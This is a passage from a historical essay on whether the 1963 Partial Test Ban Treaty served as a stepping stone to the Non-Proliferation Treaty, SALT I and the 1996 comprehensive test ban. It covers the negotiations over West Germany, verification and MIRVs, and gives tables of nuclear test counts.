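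The most detailed American account of the talks is a formerly classified history of the Johnson years by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which did much of the negotiating. The agency's staff worked from their own files and may overstate their role. But they also recorded offers Washington rejected and arguments they lost, so readers can check whether officials had the 1963 agreements in mind.

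### What else was on offer in 1963

Stone's claim that SALT could have begun in 1963 can be partly checked, because the Moscow talks that July covered more than nuclear testing. As Stone wrote, Khrushchev was ready to discuss military budgets and observation posts. Khrushchev also remarked that the Soviet Union had quite enough missiles and told Harriman that it might soon stop producing nuclear explosive material. But his negotiators tied the posts to troop withdrawals and the removal of nuclear weapons from Germany. The Americans liked the idea of the posts but did not want a budget agreement, which Rusk said would be difficult to verify.

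Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente. The events of the next few months suggest that it was not a missed opportunity to limit missiles. In January 1964, less than six months after the signing, Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles, bombers and defences. This was the obvious next step after limiting tests, but the Soviet Union objected to the inspections and would not accept a measure that preserved American superiority. It offered instead to let each side keep a small force, perhaps fewer than 100 missiles, until the end of a general disarmament process. The United States refused, partly because it would have had to give up its superiority at the start.

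Both governments had proposed limits on the weapons themselves within months of the test ban, but neither could accept the other's terms. Public satisfaction with the test ban does little to explain this failure to agree. A government under more pressure might have explored the budget idea, but a missile agreement in 1963 would have required one side to accept inferiority or the other to give up its lead.

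A more modest American proposal also failed. In the summer of 1963 the United States suggested that each side destroy 30 ageing medium bombers a month for two years, partly to gain experience with verification. The Soviet Union replied that scrapping obsolescent aircraft was not serious disarmament. The Pentagon kept its retired bombers in storage until 1967 in case the Soviets changed their minds.

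The informal gestures that Osgood admired built little trust. In April 1964 Johnson announced that the United States would cut plutonium production by 20% and uranium production by 40% over four years, while Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors. Neither side could inspect the other's plants, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubts that the Soviet Union kept its promise. When senior officials discussed non-proliferation later that year, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission raised this uncertainty, and they agreed that a treaty would need safeguards. This small step had given Washington a reason to ask for more inspection, the issue that had already prevented a full test ban. The parallel restraint on military budgets ended in recriminations over Vietnam.

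One early success was a United Nations resolution of October 1963 against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, a ban that became part of a treaty in 1967. Khrushchev had agreed to the idea during the Moscow talks. The United States had no plans for such weapons, so by Downs's standard the agreement was shallow.

### The Irish resolution and the Chinese bomb

The campaign for a non-proliferation treaty began before the test ban. Ireland proposed a resolution at the United Nations in 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents. The General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution in 1961 with the support of both superpowers, and the United States opened private talks with the Soviet Union the following year. Neri (2026), in *The CTBT*, calls the 1963 treaty a "stepping stone to the NPT", but mistakenly describes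 it as a restriction on underground tests. The test ban was signed before the NPT, which fits this claim, but the goal of non-proliferation and the talks between the superpowers predated both treaties.

The test ban was meant to help mainly by restraining China. Kennedy's advisers had considered ways to stop the Chinese nuclear programme, including military action, and thought a treaty would at least isolate Beijing. But in October 1962 Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, predicted that China would continue and that Moscow was unlikely to gain enough leverage to stop it. As Burr and Montford recount, Kennedy told Harriman to find out in Moscow whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the programme. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons.

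China tested its first bomb 14 months after the signing, so the treaty had failed in its most specific purpose. But Beijing's refusal to sign, and its attacks on Moscow for signing, had at least shown that China would continue its programme. This fits Watson's idea that small agreements reveal who will cooperate, although Washington learned about a country that stayed outside the treaty and much less about the Soviet Union.

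The Chinese test made the NPT more urgent because governments feared that India or Japan might follow. But concern had already been growing. In July 1964, African leaders declared that they were willing to give up nuclear weapons by agreement, and officials at the arms control agency were asking Washington to give non-proliferation a higher priority before the test. The test strengthened the officials' case, but they did not prevail immediately because American policy in Europe conflicted with that goal.

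### The quarrel over West Germany

The main obstacle was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for several NATO countries to jointly own and crew ships armed with nuclear missiles. Washington hoped the force would satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union thought it would bring West Germany closer to a bomb and refused any treaty that allowed the force. Moscow took this position in the 1962 talks, and the test ban did not change it.

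For the next three years Washington tried to have both the force and the treaty. William Foster, the director of the arms control agency, warned in 1965 that it might lose both, and in July he argued that non-proliferation should no longer come second. Other senior officials disagreed, and the US draft treaty presented in August still protected the force. The Soviet draft in September banned giving other countries' military units control over nuclear weapons, even under an alliance command.

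The plan failed mainly because most allies did not want it. American officials wrote, in answers prepared for allied governments and declassified by the National Security Archive, that at most two allies still wanted to keep open the option of a multilateral force. By the summer of 1966, Foster's agency considered the project dead. The Pentagon was content to give allies a bigger role in nuclear planning and keep NATO's existing arrangements, under which American nuclear weapons stayed in American custody in peacetime.

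Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, found a solution that autumn. Gromyko suggested that the treaty list only what it prohibited, not what it allowed. It could then ban the transfer of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the Multilateral Force without mentioning it or NATO. Johnson supported this approach because he did not want to renounce the force publicly. Alberque (2017) shows that the two governments wrote the treaty's first two articles together so that NATO's existing arrangements would be compatible with them.

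The West Germans were angry that Washington had gone to Moscow first, and Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger publicly attacked Foster by name. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records a January 1967 discussion between Foster and the West German ambassador about whether a future European federation could have nuclear weapons. The American position was that a true federation could inherit the weapons of a member such as France. In April Foster gave his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, a list of such American interpretations of the treaty and warned that opposing them would cause serious problems. Roshchin replied only that they did not bind his government. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), Moscow tolerated the arrangements in order to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands.

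The historian Marc Trachtenberg makes the strongest argument for connecting this bargain to 1963. *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the test ban as part of a wider East–West settlement in which West Germany would remain non-nuclear. Joining the test ban made an independent West German weapons programme harder, though West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons. The test ban may have been part of the settlement, but it left open the hardest question, West Germany's access to American nuclear weapons, which the superpowers argued over for three more years.

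Inspection took still longer to settle. The superpowers presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967 with the safeguards article blank. West Germany, Italy and their partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, wanted to keep their own inspectors, but Moscow said this would mean allies inspecting one another. The compromise of January 1968 let Euratom's members negotiate as a group with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would check that no material went to weapons. The test ban had no inspectors, so it had given negotiators no experience with these problems.

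### The unfinished test ban as a debt

The drafters of the NPT borrowed from the 1963 treaty. In April 1965 Johnson's senior advisers agreed that the new treaty should have a similar withdrawal clause. The NPT also names the same three governments as depositaries, which receive signatures and ratifications, so a country could sign in a capital that recognized it, as East Germany did in Moscow. Delcoigne, in *The Test Ban Treaty*, a tenth-anniversary collection from 1973, sees a further connection in the first article of each treaty. The parties to the 1963 treaty promised not to encourage or take part in forbidden tests anywhere, and the nuclear powers in the NPT promised not to help or encourage other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. These borrowings probably saved some argument, but they settled none of the disputes that delayed the NPT.

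Non-nuclear states used the 1963 test ban to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Its preamble had stated the aim of ending all nuclear tests, which the superpowers had not done. Countries now being asked to give up nuclear weapons permanently could treat that aim as an obligation and demand that the nuclear powers begin to meet it.

In September 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee declared that concrete measures against the arms race should accompany a non-proliferation treaty or come after it. In November the General Assembly adopted their principles, including a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Both superpowers voted for the resolution, but neither accepted that the treaty should depend on specific disarmament measures. Sweden called for parallel talks on several measures, including a full test ban. India said that ending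 production of nuclear explosive material was crucial. Italy and Japan suggested letting countries leave the NPT if disarmament made no progress within five years, but Rusk thought Moscow would find this unacceptable.

The August 1967 draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no article on disarmament. The superpowers added one by January 1968, and Sweden then won three changes. The preamble would recall the determination expressed in the 1963 treaty to end all nuclear tests, the disarmament article would explicitly mention nuclear disarmament, and a majority of parties could request a review conference every five years. At Britain's suggestion, the reviews would also cover the preamble. Non-nuclear states could therefore use the conferences to ask about progress toward a full test ban, but they had no penalty to impose if they were dissatisfied.

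Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The superpowers rejected stronger versions. They would not list specific measures, as West Germany and others wanted, or accept Brazil's proposal that nuclear powers negotiate a disarmament treaty at the earliest possible date. They also blocked each other, with Washington refusing to mention negotiations for a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and Moscow refusing to mention limits on strategic missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted by the National Security Archive, found it "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously", given the loose wording.

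The United States soon gave the NPT's other signatories reason to doubt its commitment to a full test ban. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had reluctantly accepted the paragraph on testing in the treaty's preamble and reserved the right to reconsider the policy behind it. The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and 62 countries signed that day. When the Geneva committee met two weeks later, the United States, for the first time in years, did not advocate a full test ban. Seaborg and the Joint Chiefs wanted to continue underground tests for new missile and missile-defence warheads. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the arms control agency, warned that retreating from the policy could be disastrous for the NPT, but the president did not reaffirm it.

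This record offers some of the best evidence for both the stepping-stone and safety-valve readings. The unfulfilled promise of a full test ban in the 1963 preamble gave non-nuclear states something to cite in 1968, and it was written into the larger Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the underground testing that the 1963 treaty allowed also affected American policy, because it had become part of weapons programmes that officials were unwilling to interrupt. Sweden and India would probably have demanded a test ban even without the 1963 preamble, since pressure for one was much older.

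The NPT may also have diverted attention from other arms control measures. According to *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, the Geneva committee gave most of its effort to that treaty from July 1965 to April 1968 and spent little time on anything else. The two co-chairmen controlled the committee, and both wanted the NPT. But their disagreement over inspection would still have blocked a full test ban, so the committee's focus on the NPT was at most a secondary cause of delay.

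### How the missile talks began

The immediate reason for SALT was the prospect of missile defences. In November 1966 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence, announced that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy them. Such defences can provoke an arms race because the other side may build more missiles to get through them, fearing that it could otherwise no longer retaliate after an attack. President Johnson made this argument in a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, which the American ambassador delivered in January 1967. The arms control agency's summary of the letter mentions no appeal to the test ban.

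Kosygin agreed in February to exchange views on both offensive and defensive weapons. But a Soviet statement the next day complained that Washington was using "stability" as an excuse to preserve a strategic situation in which the United States was ahead. In March the Americans proposed starting talks in Moscow on 12 April, but received no answer.

Johnson and Kosygin met in June at Glassboro, New Jersey, while Kosygin was in the United States for a United Nations debate on the Arab–Israeli war. Over lunch, McNamara explained why missile defences were destabilizing to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive describes as "bemused". Kosygin could not see why a weapon that saved lives was worse than one that took them, and he was shocked when McNamara argued that offensive missiles were the better value. The Foreign Service Journal calls this the first time that the United States made the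 case to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defences, although Johnson had already done so in his letter. Kosygin would not set a date for talks.

China then influenced American policy again. It tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June, and in September McNamara announced a light missile defence against a possible Chinese attack. The arms control agency had warned that deployment might endanger continued adherence to the 1963 test ban. The warning, one of the few mentions of the test ban in the American debate over missile defences, did not change the decision.

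Moscow became more willing to negotiate in May and June 1968. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the timing to parity, since the Soviet Union could by then expect to match the American number of missiles. This is consistent with Soviet statements since 1964, when Soviet officials rejected a freeze that would have left them behind. The Americans were slower to accept equality. In the spring of 1968 the Joint Chiefs still wanted any agreement to preserve an overall American lead in numbers. In a later exchange on principles, the Pentagon wanted to remove the word "equal" from a Soviet reference to "equal security". Officials settled on "security should be assured equally for both sides", which was politically different enough from the Soviet phrase to be acceptable.

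The NPT also helped. Johnson announced the forthcoming missile talks at its signing ceremony, and one principle Washington proposed in September was that limiting the superpowers' own missiles would make their efforts to restrain other countries more credible. There is therefore better documentary evidence that the NPT was a stepping stone to SALT than that the test ban was. But Johnson had been seeking the talks since January 1967, and a desire to honour Article VI does not explain why Moscow waited until parity was close.

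Satellites removed another obstacle, as Downs argued. In 1964 the American proposal for a freeze had required inspections on Soviet soil. By August 1968 Johnson had approved a plan that would rely, if necessary, on "national means", such as photographs from space. The Joint Chiefs and the CIA had still objected to relying on such methods for missiles in 1967, so the test ban, which also relied on each side's own instruments, had apparently not persuaded them to trust this kind of verification.

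Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968, on the eve of an announcement of formal talks and a summit. Johnson postponed the talks, but in September his aides were exchanging statements of principle with the Soviet ambassador, and after the election he invited President-elect Richard Nixon to accompany him to a summit. Nixon declined, and the Soviet leaders preferred to wait for the new administration. On the day Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to discuss strategic arms, as Russian Life (2007) notes. Nixon soon adopted "sufficiency" as the goal for American forces, and SALT opened on 17 November, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The invasion had delayed the talks by more than a year but had not removed either side's reasons to negotiate.

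### The terms of 1972 and the missing limit on MIRVs

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, let each country defend only its capital and one field of missiles. The Interim Agreement's freeze on missile launchers was to last five years. The terms were fairly close to the position that Johnson had approved in August 1968:

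| Subject | American position, August 1968 | Agreements of May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Freeze on launchers | No new silos for intercontinental missiles |
| Submarine missiles | Freeze on missile submarines | More launchers allowed in exchange for retiring older ones |
| Missile defences | Equal, fixed number of launchers on land | Two sites for each country |
| Bombers | Not covered | Not covered |
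| MIRVs | Not covered | Not covered |
| Verification | National means if Moscow refused anything more | National means |

The last omission, MIRVs, mattered most. A MIRV is a missile that carries several warheads, each able to hit a different target. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the Interim Agreement allowed modernization within certain dimensions. The agreement counted launchers, so a country could keep the same number of missiles and still multiply its warheads.

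*SALT Treaties* attributes part of this to the delay after Czechoslovakia, because the United States successfully tested and developed MIRVs between the autumn of 1968 and the autumn of 1969. The internal record suggests the chance of a ban was already slim. On 7 August 1968, before the invasion, senior officials had agreed that MIRV flight tests should proceed on schedule. Still, the Pentagon thought the Soviets might ask for a ban, so the subject could at least have come up in prompt talks. In October Fisher urged Rusk to recommend immediate talks and warned that continued testing might keep them from succeeding. Rusk declined to send this advice to the president.

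Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls the failure to limit MIRVs the "MIRV mistake" of Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. They had a chance to correct it in 1970, when the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, which would have allowed it to catch up in testing. Each offer included a condition the other side was almost certain to reject. But the omission began under Johnson, whose officials wanted MIRVs for the same reason they wanted to continue underground tests.

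Like the 1963 test ban, SALT I limited what the superpowers could agree to stop and left them free to pursue the technology they valued most. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was a more substantial restraint, because it closed off a competition that both countries had started.

### The hotline in war and in SALT

In 1962 the United States proposed a hotline with Moscow, along with observation posts, exchanges of military missions and advance notice of major military movements. The Soviet Union accepted only the hotline as a separate measure. Britain and France later set up similar links with Moscow, but the other measures did not immediately follow.

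Kosygin and Johnson used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Kosygin sent the first message on the morning of 5 June, and the two governments exchanged about twenty over the next six days. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the line to explain that American aircraft were going to investigate, so that Soviet forces nearby would not mistake their purpose. The hotline's designers had worried about this kind of misunderstanding. The hotline clearly did its job, though nobody can say whether a slower message would have led to a clash.

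The hotline's contribution to SALT is much harder to find. Johnson made his main approaches to Kosygin in 1967 and 1968 through ambassadors, and the two met at Glassboro because the Six-Day War had brought Kosygin to the United Nations. Tensions over the Middle East apparently also slowed the NPT. Washington was ready to submit a partial draft in June 1967, but Moscow took nearly two months to approve it. A direct line could help leaders avoid an accident without making them more eager for a treaty.

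In September 1968 the Soviet side suggested that the missile talks include a study of ways to prevent accidental crises. This led to one of the first results of SALT, an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, which the superpowers signed on 30 September 1971 together with an agreement to modernize the hotline. Under the first agreement, each side promised to guard against the accidental or unauthorized use of its weapons and to notify the other at once of an unexplained nuclear incident that could create a risk of war. Each would also give advance notice of missile launches that went beyond its territory in the other's direction. The hotline agreement added two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet in origin.

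These agreements revived part of the 1962 list, and the accident agreement named the hotline as the channel for urgent messages. One communication measure thus served as a modest stepping stone to another, but the larger effect went in the opposite direction, from SALT to the hotline. Both agreements were easier to reach than the missile limits, which took another eight months.

### Rival explanations and the limits of the archives

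People who took part in the diplomacy tended to see 1963 as a beginning. Delcoigne, writing a year after SALT I, described the test ban, the NPT and the missile agreements as a "continuing process" that began in 1963. In the same collection, the account by the British test ban negotiator Michael Wright contains evidence for all three readings. He wrote that the treaty "broke the ice", but he also credited the Cuban crisis with the final push towards it and thought the impulse towards international control had slackened since. He attributed the pressure for the NPT to non-nuclear states' fear that their neighbours would get the bomb.

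Archival historians give more weight to interests that lasted throughout the period. In *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt (2023) argues that the existing nuclear powers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to everyone and so preserve their own dominance. On this account, the test ban and the NPT both came from that aim, which fits the no-effect reading well. It also explains why the superpowers could cooperate on the NPT during the Vietnam War. In a review of Hunt's book, John Maurer emphasizes that the treaty also came out of bargains with allies and developing countries. Those bargains matter for Article VI, which neither superpower would have needed if they had been dealing only with each other.

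SALT needs a different explanation, because the superpowers' limits on other countries' weapons did not automatically extend to their own. In *The Double Game* (2017), James Cameron stresses American domestic politics, especially Congress's growing opposition to missile defences, which made it sensible for Nixon to trade those defences for limits on Soviet missiles. Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) argues that Nixon's officials used SALT to restrain Soviet numbers while protecting American advantages in technology, which helps explain why they did not give up MIRVs. Neither account depends on the test ban, although both concern a period when talks with Moscow were already normal.

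Parity is a strong explanation for SALT because it accounts for both the Soviet refusal of a freeze in 1964 and the change in 1968. Satellites explain how SALT could work without inspectors, but not why the governments wanted it. China's bomb made the NPT more urgent and gave Washington a reason to build missile defences, but the planned Multilateral Force still held up the treaty for two years after the first Chinese test. Washington's decision to give up that plan was the decisive change for the NPT. The test ban supplied some wording and a promise that other countries could invoke, but these would not have been enough without that decision.

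The archives provide better evidence of motives than of what would have happened without the test ban. They show when an official dropped an objection and sometimes why. But the National Security Archive warns that its NPT collection mainly reflects the State Department's view, with little from the White House, and that a full history would need archives in many countries. The arms control agency's historians did not use other agencies' archives either. Much of the evidence about Soviet motives in both sources comes from what Soviet diplomats chose to tell Americans.

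Where the records don't mention the test ban, the omission is also hard to interpret, because officials rarely write down what they take for granted. By 1967 nobody in Washington had to prove that the Senate would approve a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, or that Moscow would sign one that left the Americans ahead, because both had happened in 1963. Without the test ban, the NPT's negotiators might have had to argue about these two questions first, or fear of a German or Indian bomb might have led them to settle both within a few weeks.

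## Counts of tests and warheads, and the missing full test ban

One well-known complaint against the 1963 test ban rests on a count of nuclear tests. Boyer wrote that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The count is right for those years, but the comparison changes if other years are used.

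### Testing before and after the treaty

The yearly totals below come from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a survey for SIPRI:

| Year | US tests | US tests underground | Soviet tests | Soviet tests underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1955 | 18 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1957 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
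| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 10 | 59 | 1 |
| 1962 | 96 | 57 | 79 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 48 | 18 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 42 | 17 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 56 | 17 | 17 |

Other lists differ slightly, but not enough to affect the comparison. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* puts the American total for all years at 1,030, or 1,054 including joint tests with Britain. SIPRI counts 1,032 because it includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

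The empty years do affect it. From the end of October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium on testing, which the Soviet Union broke in September 1961. Boyer's earlier period therefore includes nearly three years in which the United States tested nothing. It also includes the rush to finish tests before the moratorium and the burst of testing that followed it. The result changes with the way one handles these years:

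| Period | US tests | Share underground | Soviet tests | Share underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–62, the five years before 1963 | 183 | 45% | 172 | 1% |
| 1956–58 and 1961–62, the last five years with tests | 233 | 37% | 197 | 1% |
| 1954–58, the five years to the start of the moratorium | 151 | 14% | 75 | 0% |
| 1964–68, the five years after 1963 | 229 | 100% | 75 | 100% |
| 1954–62, nine years | 257 | 34% | 213 | 1% |
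| 1964–72, nine years | 365 | 100% | 157 | 100% |

Boyer's comparison shows American testing rising by a quarter. Leaving out the two years without tests turns this into a very small fall, but that counts both bursts of testing and ignores the pause between them. Nine-year periods are probably the fairest because they are long enough to include the pause and both bursts. They show that Boyer was right about the United States, where testing rose by 42%, but Soviet testing fell by 26%. The combined total rose by 11%.

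The treaty's effect on where tests took place also differed between the two countries. The United States was already moving underground. It conducted 57 underground tests in 1962 and never matched that number after the treaty. Burr and Montford record that in October 1961 Seaborg told Kennedy the expensive underground tests would continue, partly to improve the technique in case atmospheric tests were banned. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before 1963. It tested nothing in 1963 and only nine devices in 1964, so the treaty may well have slowed its programme for a while. McNamara made a similar point to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, boasting that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviets could never obtain.

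After 1963 the two countries set off another 1,177 nuclear devices, about two-thirds of their combined total, and a full test ban would have prohibited all of them.

### Warheads and fallout

Stockpiles kept growing as well. The United States had about 28,000 warheads in 1963 and about 31,000 at the peak in 1967, according to declassified figures. The total fell to roughly 27,000 by 1972, but the country was putting several warheads on each of its newer missiles, which SALT did not prohibit. Outside analysts estimate that the Soviet Union had about 4,000 warheads in 1963, more than 14,000 in 1972 and at least 40,000 at the peak in 1986.

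These numbers are poor evidence that the treaty did harm. Kennedy had never promised that it would reduce stockpiles, and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to catch up after the missile crisis. But the numbers do count against the more hopeful version of the stepping-stone reading, in which restraint spreads from testing to the weapons themselves, because any such spread took more than twenty years.

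The treaty clearly succeeded in reducing fallout. In 1961 and 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union and France conducted 176 tests in the atmosphere or under water. From 1964 until atmospheric testing ended in 1980, there were 69 worldwide, all French or Chinese. Total explosive power fell even further. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, lists 247 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) for all Soviet atmospheric tests and about 32 for all French and Chinese ones, including the few that France carried out before the treaty.

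Megatons are only a rough guide to fallout, because some designs produce much more radioactive debris than others of the same power. The Arms Control Association notes that many underground tests also vented radioactive material into the air. Still, the reduction was large and mattered for health. Burr and Montford cite a study that two American health agencies completed in 2001. It tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone.

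In the decade after the treaty, the world had much less fallout, more warheads and about as many superpower tests as before. The safety-valve reading predicts this combination, in which the visible harm is gone and the competition continues. But we would also expect it if the treaty had no effect on the competition.

### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted no test ban of any kind. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in nuclear weapons only through an energetic programme of tests "in all environments". Kennedy needed their support, because their testimony against a treaty would have doomed it in the Senate. They gave it a week after the signing, on four conditions that became known as safeguards:

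- an aggressive programme of underground testing
- continued support for the weapons laboratories, so that the technology would keep advancing
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better means of monitoring other countries' nuclear activities

Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation in Moscow, later called this a "high price". The third safeguard alone cost between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars. It kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready at sites in Nevada and the Pacific for atmospheric tests that never took place. Congress ended it only in 1993.

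It is less clear that the first safeguard led to more tests than would have happened anyway. The United States conducted 47 tests in 1963 and an average of 46 a year over the next five years, so the promise of vigorous testing roughly preserved the existing pace. But it made slowing down politically harder, because a president who wanted fewer tests had to go back on an assurance that had helped win the Senate's consent, and the laboratories could cite a written commitment to their future.

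A full ban would also have required concessions to the Chiefs and the laboratories. In February 1963, when a full ban was still the goal, the Atomic Energy Commission drew up a plan to reassure them. It called for strong laboratories, including a new one to study weapons effects, low-yield nuclear experiments, and test sites kept ready in Nevada and the Pacific. The commission did not get everything it asked for. But the plan suggests that the laboratories would have gained a fair amount from any test ban that reached the Senate, and that only the promise of full-scale underground tests was unique to the partial ban.

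The Chiefs had their own version of the safety-valve argument, worrying that the treaty would produce "euphoria in the world" and weaken the vigilance needed for the Cold War. Stone thought a relaxed public would stop demanding disarmament, while the Chiefs feared it would stop supporting the arms race. Both could have been right, and the two effects would then have partly cancelled out.

### Two or three inspections, or eight to ten

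The case against the partial test ban is much stronger if a full ban was achievable. On paper, the two sides were close. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States was asking for eight to ten but would privately have settled for five.

Both sides had moved a long way to get there. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some recorded tremors that might have been tests. They first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors. In 1961 they said they might accept 12. The Soviets usually offered three until late 1961, when they rejected inspections altogether and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments. In December 1962 Khrushchev again accepted inspections in principle. He said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two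 to four visits would be enough. Dean denied it, and the interpreter supported him.

Part of the American demand for inspections rested on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than scientists had thought, which meant more tremors to check. The Soviets challenged this estimate at the time, but the work was so secret that it took several years to establish that the estimate was far too high. New seismic research in 1962 corrected it and allowed the United States to lower its demand, but the Soviets took the same research as proof that inspections were unnecessary.

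A simple calculation shows what was at stake in the numbers. Suppose that instruments record 100 unidentified tremors in a year, that 10 of them are really secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test when they visit one. The chance of catching at least one is then:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 10 | 67% |
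| 5 | 42% |
| 3 | 27% |

Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so the real chances of catching a violation would have been higher, and even a one-in-four chance of being caught might deter a government from cheating. The Americans had given up far more by moving from 20 inspections to five than they would have by going from five to three, so it seems odd that the talks failed over the last two.

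The two sides had also not agreed on how the inspections would work, and Burr and Montford think that other problems would have prevented a treaty even with a compromise on the number of inspections. Khrushchev had his own reasons to keep inspectors out. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also suspected that they would be spies, and this was partly justified, since American officials had discussed inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer. When Harriman and Hailsham raised a full ban in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew the offer.

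More protest in the West might have pushed Kennedy from five inspections to three, but it would have done little about this obstacle.

The Senate was the other obstacle, and would very probably have rejected a full ban with three inspections a year. Nobody counted how senators would have voted on a full ban, so any judgement has to rely on what happened to the partial one. The 1963 treaty, which the Joint Chiefs endorsed, received 80 of 99 votes and needed 66, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides. In April 1963 the Chiefs opposed a full ban as an invitation to cheat, while conservatives in both parties were attacking the administration's plans for checking compliance as too weak. By June senior officials were reluctant to publish their latest draft because they feared a "head-on collision".

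McNamara disagreed with these critics. In 1962 he advised Kennedy that a full ban would probably benefit the United States, which was ahead in warhead design, and he later said that having no treaty was riskier than having one. Officials considered publishing the evidence of the American lead, which might have helped persuade senators, but decided against it.

The one other way to get close to a full ban was to do without inspectors. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and to suspend underground tests indefinitely while the parties worked out a system of control. The United States and Britain rejected this early in 1962. Their refusal is easy to understand, because Moscow had broken the previous moratorium only two months before making the offer and had just exploded the largest bomb in history. Still, both governments contributed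 to the failure, because Washington insisted on foreign inspectors that Moscow would not accept.

The best chance of a full test ban may have come earlier, in the spring of 1960. By then American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, with a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to their leaders, who were to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the prospect of an agreement disappeared. This happened three years before the 1963 treaty, so the treaty cannot have been the reason that chance was lost.

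### From the 150-kiloton limit to the treaty of 1996

The next limit on testing came in 1974, when the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles by specialists, describes the treaty as still in "Senate limbo" under President Reagan in the 1980s, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The two governments added a protocol to the treaty in 1990.

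The new treaty came eleven years after the superpowers' first partial test ban and was itself only partial. It banned the largest explosions, but both governments could still test warheads of moderate size, and testing did not become rare. Between 1969–73 and 1975–79, the American average fell from 32 tests a year to 19, while the Soviet average rose from 20 to 25.

One-sided restraint worked no better. In 1986 the Soviet Union conducted no tests, while the United States conducted 14. The Soviet Union resumed testing the next year, conducting 23 tests. Osgood had expected pressure to reciprocate to grow over time, but a year was evidently not long enough.

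The Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing as the Cold War ended, with their last tests in October 1990 and September 1992. Negotiations on a full ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, began in 1994. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article by an international doctors' movement, recounts that the members of the Geneva disarmament conference still could not reach the unanimity its rules required. The treaty's supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban.

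This timing fits the no-effect reading best, because the full test ban followed a change in the rivalry itself. The 1963 promise did play some part. The NPT had repeated it, and in 1995 the NPT's members called for a full test ban by 1996 when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. But non-nuclear states had been asking for a ban since the 1960s, and they succeeded only after Washington and Moscow had stopped testing.

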